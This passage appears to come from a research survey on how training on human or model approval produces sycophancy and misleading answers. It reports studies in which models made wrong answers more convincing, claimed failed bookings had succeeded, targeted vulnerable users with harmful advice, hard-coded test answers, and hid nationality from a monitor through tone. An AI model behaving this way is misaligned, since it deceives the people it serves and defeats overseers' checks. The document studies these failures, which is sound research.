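The cleanest test of ratings alone found no effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama assistant against a reward model four times, each with a different random seed. Its stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions did not change, even though the reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had found to penalize hedging. This may be because the assistant had already been through post-training and rarely hedged, which left little for the reward to change. Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts small changes in this case.

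The result changed when the researchers added a penalty for long answers. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which the reward model already scored lower. So a reward model's bias toward confidence may not show in the trained model's answers until developers correct a different bias.

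### Ignorance, guessing and approval

An assistant can state a falsehood confidently without having learned to please a rater. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two other causes. In pretraining, a model can't always distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, so it produces some of the false ones. Later, developers optimize models for benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists this scoring, RLHF, sycophancy and the chat format among the reasons that post-training harms calibration.

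Benchmarks and uninformed raters both discourage "I don't know", but they treat wrong answers differently:

| Who assigns the score | Correct claim | False claim | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical benchmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A rater who can't check | high | high | low |

A benchmark therefore rewards guessing only when the model is unsure. If the model has good evidence that the answer is no, it scores best by saying no. But a rater who hopes for a yes and can't check the answer will reward a yes even when the model has good evidence against it.

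The products that lacked the required feature are the most informative part of the marketplace study. The assistant had access to the correct answer, so neither ignorance from pretraining nor a habit of guessing under uncertainty can explain why its false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When an ordinary assistant gives a confident wrong date for a battle, the cause could be ignorance, guessing or approval gaming, and we can't tell which from the wrong date alone.

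## Answers that mislead human evaluators who have little time

In the shop experiments, a language model played the customers who gave the training ratings. Wen and colleagues instead based their training rewards on the judgments and habits of real people, then paid other people to check the resulting answers under a time limit. They wanted to know whether a model gets better at convincing people that wrong answers are right when nobody has asked it to, which they call "U-Sophistry" (the U is for "unintended"). Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Critics have since questioned whether this experiment was as natural as it seemed.

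### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Each problem comes with an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

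The researchers started from two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They fine-tuned both on example answers and then trained them with PPO on one of three rewards:

| Setting | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | A reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and their arguments |
| Reading, general | A reward model trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes |
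| Programming | 1 if the program passes the two easiest unit tests, otherwise 0 |

The programming reward uses two tests instead of ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, and the two-test reward imitates this habit. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and above the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

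### The evaluators and the clock

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, and used a training round to remove those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or pasted in answers from ChatGPT. Those who remained were probably more careful than typical raters.

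Evaluators on the reading task saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read the passage, so the evaluators had to search it for the relevant lines. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. The researchers sampled 250 questions per dataset and had evaluators judge the models' outputs from before and after training. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, and none saw the same question twice.

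In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, pay also depended on stated confidence. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict paid $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75%, a correct verdict paid $4 and a wrong one $2. "Unsure" always paid $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

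### More approval, but hardly more correct answers

Evaluators approved an output if they were more than 50% confident that it was correct. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
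| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate in the last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions can't explain the change. It is based on about 100 questions per setting.

Even before training, three minutes was very little time for evaluators on the reading task, who were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. After training on the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance, partly because they seem to have become warier of correct answers. If about half the answers were wrong and approval of correct answers had stayed the same, a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers would have raised total approval by 12 points. It rose by only 6, so evaluators must have approved correct answers less often than before.

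The error rate went up for 71% of the reading evaluators in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general setting and nine of the ten programming evaluators, so a few gullible people didn't produce these results. The programming result is still the weakest statistically (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading setting) because it depends on only ten people. The evaluators also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes in reading and, in programming, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests.

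### How the wrong answers persuaded

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to find out what had convinced them. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence or quoted selectively, but the earlier version often cited irrelevant lines, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the model defended one option throughout, its evidence looked relevant, and its errors in reasoning were less obvious.

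Programs the model wrote after RLHF usually passed the few tests that evaluators wrote, while wrong programs from before training tended to fail the first test. The programs from after training were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one case, an evaluator approved a program that passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The program from before training passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

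For programming, much of this could happen without the model learning anything about persuasion. In an invented example, 70 of 100 programs are wrong. Fifty of them fail on simple inputs, and evaluators approve 10% of those. The other 20 fail only on unusual inputs, and evaluators approve 80% of those. The false positive rate is then 30%. If training fixes the simple failures in 18 of the 50 programs, but those 18 still fail on unusual inputs, all 70 programs are still wrong. Evaluators now approve 10% of 32 programs and 80% of 38, so the false positive rate rises to 48%, which is close to the real result. The rate rises because more of the wrong programs have errors that are hard to spot, even though each kind of error is as easy to spot as before.

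This is still approval gaming, since the programs get approval they don't merit because of a known gap in how people check code. Fixing the unusual cases earned no reward. When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions, correctness went up and the false positive rate rose far less. Programming evaluators became better calibrated. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing because this reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators were left unsure.

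Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe on the model's internal activations. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector validated on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that arise from ordinary optimization, though this result comes from one type of probe on one small model.

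### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reexamined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog track post at the machine learning conference ICLR. Hoping to build on the work, they first reran the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published pre-PPO model already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

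They traced this to missing text. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86–88% of examples lacked enough text to settle the answer. The policy therefore had to guess on most questions. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

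Chandna and colleagues regard both as serious bugs that no developer would want in a production pipeline. They think the bugs, though apparently accidental, put the experiment in the same class as experiments that build in the deception they find. They add that the paper never mentions these features, which is nearly right. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the same list also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw the passage's opening. Most readers would therefore take the omission for shorthand.

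The critics then fixed the set-up. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required the newer Llama-3.1-8B because Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. Another training curve, in their appendix, runs from 36% to 70%. Because 36% is below chance on a two-option question, part of that increase may come from the model learning to finish its answers in the required format.

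The repaired run shows that RLHF can make a model much better at this task. It doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Even if those answers did become more convincing, higher accuracy would leave fewer of them for evaluators to approve. In the original general setting, roughly 22% of all answers were both wrong and approved before training (48% were wrong, and evaluators approved 46.7% of those), compared with 35% afterwards. If evaluators approved the repaired model's wrong answers at the same 70.2% rate as after the original training, only about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved.

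### An ablation that cuts both ways

The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that reverses one change to see what effect it had. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy.

| Model and prompts | Story missing or cut | Full story |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | Reward rises, accuracy slips from about 52% to about 50% | Not run |
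| Updated (Llama 3.1, reasoning first) | Accuracy stays near chance, no "reward hacking" | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row is strong evidence that the missing text kept the model from learning to answer correctly. The left column conflicts with Chandna and colleagues' claim that the reward hacking they saw was "entirely due" to the two missing-text problems. Both problems were present in the ablation, yet they report that the reward hacking had gone, so either the older model or the older prompts must also have contributed. They didn't test which, and argue that the original result is fragile in either case.

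Their definition of reward hacking makes the disagreement look larger than it is. They count a run as reward hacking only if the training reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose without a matching gain in correctness. Accuracy fell by only about two points in the original run, so a run whose accuracy stays at chance isn't very different. If the reward also rose in the ablation, the model received more reward for arguments that were correct no more often, which is enough for approval gaming. On that broader definition, the missing text may well explain most of the effect, but then the ablation did not eliminate the hacking.

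### A realistic rater or a broken pipeline?

When Chandna and colleagues raised these problems, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates them. Earlier research on overseeing stronger models, they said, had also withheld the text from judges. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They still consider the result unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such.

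The argument about raters is partly convincing. Evaluators who had the whole passage still did only a little better than chance before training, so a judge without the passage isn't an unreasonable stand-in for a person with three minutes. But it is more limited than a person, who can look up a suspicious quotation. The judges in the earlier research could also see which quotations a program had verified. The reward model could do neither, so the policy lost no reward for inventing quotations.

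The defense of truncation is weaker. Cutting the policy's copy of the story removes its main way of being right and doesn't imitate any limitation of the rater. A developer who noticed that a reading model had never received the text would fix it. If other teams make the same mistake, that would show that the problem is common, but not that it comes from human feedback.

The policy may have been somewhat better able to find the correct answers than the critics suggest. GPT-4o checked whether the shortened story settled the answer unambiguously, and a story can hint at an answer without settling it. Wen and colleagues also reported more correct answers when they used true correctness as the training reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could learn something about which answers were right when its reward depended on correctness.

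Neither team ran the comparison that would best separate the two problems, in which the policy reads the whole story and the reward model doesn't. That setup also most resembles a capable assistant judged by a hurried rater. In the marketplace study, the assistant could read the product table and its customer couldn't, and it still learned to claim features that the table ruled out. Letting the policy see the truth may therefore not be enough if the evaluator can't see it. But customers in that study almost always preferred to hear "yes". Someone reading an argument about a story has no such preference, and the right answer may be easier to defend for a policy that knows it.

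### The programming result

The criticism weakens the programming result less. The code cut short roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions, so the policy could read most problems in full. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense code and could partly explain why evaluators found the programs hard to follow. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain a model on this task.

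Unlike the reading reward, the programming reward partly checked correctness. It ran each program, and passing two tests is real, if weak, evidence that a program works. The researchers had modeled the reward on how their own evaluators checked programs, so it isn't very surprising that the resulting programs got past those evaluators. But in the cases Wen and colleagues describe, the evaluators wrote three to five tests of their own, which the policy had not seen during training, so programs optimized to pass one shallow check also passed others.

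This setting is the furthest from RLHF as developers practice it, because no person or learned model rated anything during training. The result is better evidence about weak automatic checks that resemble human checks than about RLHF itself. The sample was also small, at ten students, and the p-value was just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The reading results therefore support the claim that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing to people under time pressure if the policy usually can't find the truth and the reward can't recognize it. Nobody has disputed the human measurements. The evaluators approved far more wrong answers, even though they had the passage that the reward model lacked. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF meets these conditions. Some prompts in any large training set probably do, such as a question about an obscure subject that neither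 the model nor the rater knows, but on many other prompts accuracy earns a higher rating.

### Raters' mistakes without a trained deceiver

Raters overlook errors even when nobody has optimized the answers against their ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group to rate the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors or contradictions of the source did.

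The researchers then instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The crowdworkers also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than the models' normal answers, but the researchers' own check found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

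A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favor assertiveness over accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2 13B, which had extensive RLHF training and sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that RLHF caused the assertive tone.

Giving evaluators more time doesn't always help, because they may spend it looking for confirmation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right. In one of their studies, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could research the claims online. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

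In their other study, some participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. These participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a model argued for an assigned answer that was correct half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, which made the judges less accurate. None of these experiments trained a model on the participants' verdicts, so they show which mistakes a model could exploit, but not whether training would teach it to do so.

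### When answers become hard to check for another reason

Evaluators can also get worse at judging solutions when the model isn't trained on approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math and rewarded only correct final answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones before the model was trained this way, but afterwards they were slower and less accurate. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

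A higher error rate among evaluators is not enough to show that a model has learned to win approval, since a confusing solution might just as easily make a rater reject a correct answer as accept a wrong one. The false positive rate in the study by Wen and colleagues is better evidence because it counts only wrong outputs that people accepted.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, called the verifier, which learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The main model earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions.

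Over several rounds, the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions, until they did as well as they had before any training. By then the model solved substantially more problems than it had at the start, though still fewer than the model trained on correctness alone. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but that finding comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Rewarding a model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to a weaker judge thus made its work easier for people to check.

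The researchers also dropped that requirement and trained new models only to raise the verifier's score. This comes closest to ordinary RLHF, except that the verifier had learned from known correct answers instead of people's choices. They counted the verifier as beaten once the model's accuracy fell below 20%. A verifier with a thousandth of the main model's computing power remained beatable until the fifth round. One with a hundredth could not be beaten from the second round on, at least in the 8,000 training steps that the researchers tried.

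## Ratings from users of a deployed product

A company with a popular assistant can get some of its ratings free from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under the answers to their own questions, instead of paying annotators for all of them. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

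### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains each update with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory (what ChatGPT remembers about a user) and fresher data.

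Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable results and released the update because of the users' reactions.

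The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

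The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal. If users overrate agreement, training on their clicks makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in an A/B test. Releasing whichever model users prefer is also a form of best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of answers. The expert testers' job was instead to judge whether the model followed the intent of OpenAI's rules.

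### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI established that it added the thumbs signal and that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous one, but it was less sure why. In what it called an early assessment, it said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither of its two public statements describes a training run without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase that signal caused.

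Invented numbers can illustrate the suspected mechanism. If the total reward is a weighted sum of signals, the reward gap between agreeing with a false belief and correcting it is the sum of each signal's gap, with the same weights. Suppose the gap is −0.5 for the primary signal, which favors correcting the belief, and +1 for the clicks, which favor agreeing with it.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on clicks | Total gap | Agreement after training |
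|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.2 | 22% |
| 60% | 40% | +0.1 | 34% |

The last column starts from a model that agrees 30% of the time and uses the same optimization strength as the earlier worked example (β = 2). Sycophancy falls with the first mix and rises with the second, even though the two signals are the same in both. Adding clicks could therefore help or harm, depending on their weight.

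Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause. Every update repeats it on example answers written by people or existing models, and most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured was present after that stage. OpenAI hasn't said whether the example answers for the April update differed much from earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said OpenAI would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Like other hindsight feedback, long-term satisfaction would expose more bad advice, but using it would give up some of the protection of myopic training because it could reward a model for gradually influencing a user over many conversations.

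### Users and paid annotators

A developer can train annotators, dismiss careless ones and instruct them to check facts. Users get no such instructions and may rate an answer highly because it was correct, because it was funny or because it took their side in an argument. They are also rating answers to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be worst.

Users have some advantages as judges. Someone who has run the suggested code knows whether it worked, while an annotator reading the same answer may not. But having more at stake doesn't seem to make users less likely to prefer agreeable answers. In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed, the margin in favor of more agreeable answers rose from 7.8% at low stakes to 16.3% at high stakes among Chatbot Arena's real users. It fell from 12.5% to 2.9% among HH-RLHF's crowd-workers, who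 only imagined being the user.

A model also usually has more information about its user than about an annotator, because the user's messages and stored profile can reveal personal weaknesses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about which annotator will rate its answer, so it can use only tactics that work on average across all annotators. The exception is an annotator who also writes the conversation.

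A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a harmful answer raises the rating by g among susceptible users, who make up a share p of the population, and lowers it by l among everyone else. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gains from giving this answer only if

$$p\,g \;>\; (1-p)\,l$$

If g and l are equal, more than half of users must be susceptible. If only 2% are, g must be more than 49 times l. A model that can recognize susceptible users can give them the harmful answer and everyone else a good one, so it gains from targeting them however rare they are.

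### Simulated users and a vulnerable 2%

Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which can learn from separate good and bad examples without pairs of answers to the same prompt.

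| Setting | Rated turns | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with their politics | To agree strongly with even extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | Not hearing about a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
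| Advice about a risky action | 2 | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |

The researchers prompted the simulated users to approve of bad behavior, so the model was rewarded for it. The model still had to discover that behavior by random sampling, which its safety training made harder, but it did so within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

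Only the therapy and political settings confined the reward to one turn. In the other two, the researchers scored a conversation by its average rating over two turns, so the first reply could be rewarded for a high second rating. This matters little for the lie about a booking, which pleased the user immediately. But the risky advice led users to do something that improved their later ratings, so it is better evidence of multi-step reward hacking than of approval gaming within a single step. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm.

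In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. Notes in the model's "memory" described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Each conversation had one rated reply, so this targeting did not depend on any later reward.

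The model could also learn to target susceptible users without the word "gullible". In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the researchers replaced the word with a favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target people by color faster than it had by descriptions of character. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, and the model had to work out the user's type over several turns. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others, so it often targeted the wrong people.

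Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Training on user feedback often had no effect on the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity, including in the 2% experiment. This is a more extreme version of OpenAI's experience with offline evaluations, because a test that doesn't include the vulnerable users can't measure how the model treats them.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training reduced harm in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to notice.

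Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give feedback like the simulated users'. The 2% result supports that argument, provided that this minority rewards harmful answers as reliably as the simulated users did and that something in the conversation identifies them. There is no evidence that the GPT-4o update targeted anyone in this way.

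### What real users prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how people rate sycophantic advice. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In a third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

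Participants in all three experiments rated sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. After the live chat, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Training on these quality ratings would reward advice that made people less likely to apologize.

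Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective," "fair" or "honest," and rated them higher on integrity, so they didn't seem to be knowingly choosing comfort over honesty. Asking users to rate honesty instead of satisfaction might therefore not remove the bias.

The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often interpreted neutral replies as support. The experiments can't show, then, whether users want more affirmation than assistants now give. In the live chats, the model was also given only the participant's side of each conflict, so some participants may have deserved the support they received. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the community had judged the person to be in the wrong.

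*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini created with system prompts: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and an ordinary assistant with no special instructions as the baseline. In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day workweek. In another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written.

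Users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. Users seem to have penalized resistance without rewarding extra flattery, although each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed small differences. If this holds more widely, user ratings would discourage a developer from making this model more willing to disagree, but would not necessarily encourage the developer to make it ever more flattering.

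The objective version resisted pressure much better in a separate test. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version's accuracy was 81.9%, against 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. But the raters were discussing opinions and emails, so they weren't penalizing correct answers to those questions. They may have disliked the objective version's manner. The final emails were also about equally good whichever version people used, so these ratings don't show that users preferred worse help.

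### Sycophancy that comes from context

An assistant can become more sycophantic without new training if it receives more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by giving their 14 models the same messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed writer.

Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. It depended on the profile matching the user, since a different person's profile made little difference and a long conversation about science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The increase shrank to 2.42 points when that conversation came between the profile and the message.

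Memory may also explain changes in a deployed product. The GPT-4o update changed memory as well as the reward, and OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally. An assistant with memory may give a sycophantic answer that the same model might not have given if it had received the question alone.

The experiment doesn't show why models respond to profiles this way. They may have learned from human text that writers adapt to their readers, or training on ratings may have rewarded them for telling particular people what they wanted to hear, as happened with the simulated users. Testing the same models before and after training on ratings, with and without profiles, would help separate these explanations. The size of the effect in real products is also uncertain, because the experiment was a stress test that used synthetic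 profiles and messages written to elicit agreement.

### Sycophancy levels in 2026

Without profiles, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in anywhere from almost none to nearly half of their answers. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

GPT-5.4-mini is a more recent model that is still sycophantic by default. Naveed and Fain found that the baseline version agreed with users' stated views on 71.7% of questions from a survey about language research, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. Some agreement is coincidental, but the 17-point difference came entirely from the system prompt.

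Anthropic said in June 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Developers who train against sycophancy therefore also have to watch for the opposite fault.

Sycophancy scores from different tests are hard to combine into an overall level. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's input is a question instead of an assertion. It also notes that researchers usually rely on automated judges without checking them against people's perception of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check theirs against human labels, so their comparison of 14 models on the same messages is more informative than comparing rates from separate studies.

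## Models and agents trained against judges of their actions

The evidence closest to step-level approval comes from the experiments that Farquhar and colleagues ran to support MONA. These experiments mainly tested whether myopic training stops agents from gaming rewards over several steps, so the results are less informative about agents that fool the overseer within one step.

### Writing tests, then code

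In one experiment, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a short programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles. It wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the same model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that the program passed.

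The table shows some invented outcomes for the triangle problem. The reward for tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for code, and the table leaves out a few small penalties.

| Tests | Program | Reward for tests | Reward for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied triangles | An honest attempt that passes six tests | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ten isosceles triangles | Always answers "true" | 0.1 | 1.0 |
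| Ten varied triangles | Looks up the ten expected answers | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors both tricks over the honest attempt. Under myopic training, either set of tests earns 0.1, so the agent gains nothing from choosing only isosceles triangles unless easy tests are also easier to get right.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents ten times with each method, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, the agents learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. Their programs earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents earned lower rewards but did better on the held-back tests, although they had also tried writing tests with identical outputs during training.

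MONA does not remove the incentive to look up the expected answers, because a program that hard-codes them earns its full reward in the same step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this failure but argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones. Anyone reading this program would probably notice the list of answers. But the reward came from running the tests, so hard-coding exploits an automatic score, not an overseer's judgment. Hard-coding can't have become the dominant strategy in the MONA runs, since hard-coded programs would fail most of the held-back tests.

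The test-writing step is close to step-level approval, because a model rates the tests before the program exists. However, the held-back tests measured the quality of the programs, so they can't show whether the agent also learned to write bad tests that the judge accepted. The researchers also made the starting point artificially weak, because Gemini was already good at these problems. To leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected what the agents explored.

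### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the loan experiment, the agent first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten text. A fixed monitor model penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision scored as correct, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

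Agents with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet they hardly ever triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, two applicants, both teachers, were identical except that one was Welsh and the other English. Each had an income only $355 a year above their expenses. The agent described "a very low debt-to-income ratio" in its summary of the Welsh applicant, but warned of an "extremely low margin" in its summary of the English one.

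To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The ordinary agents then did much worse. The MONA agents scored about the same as before, which was roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

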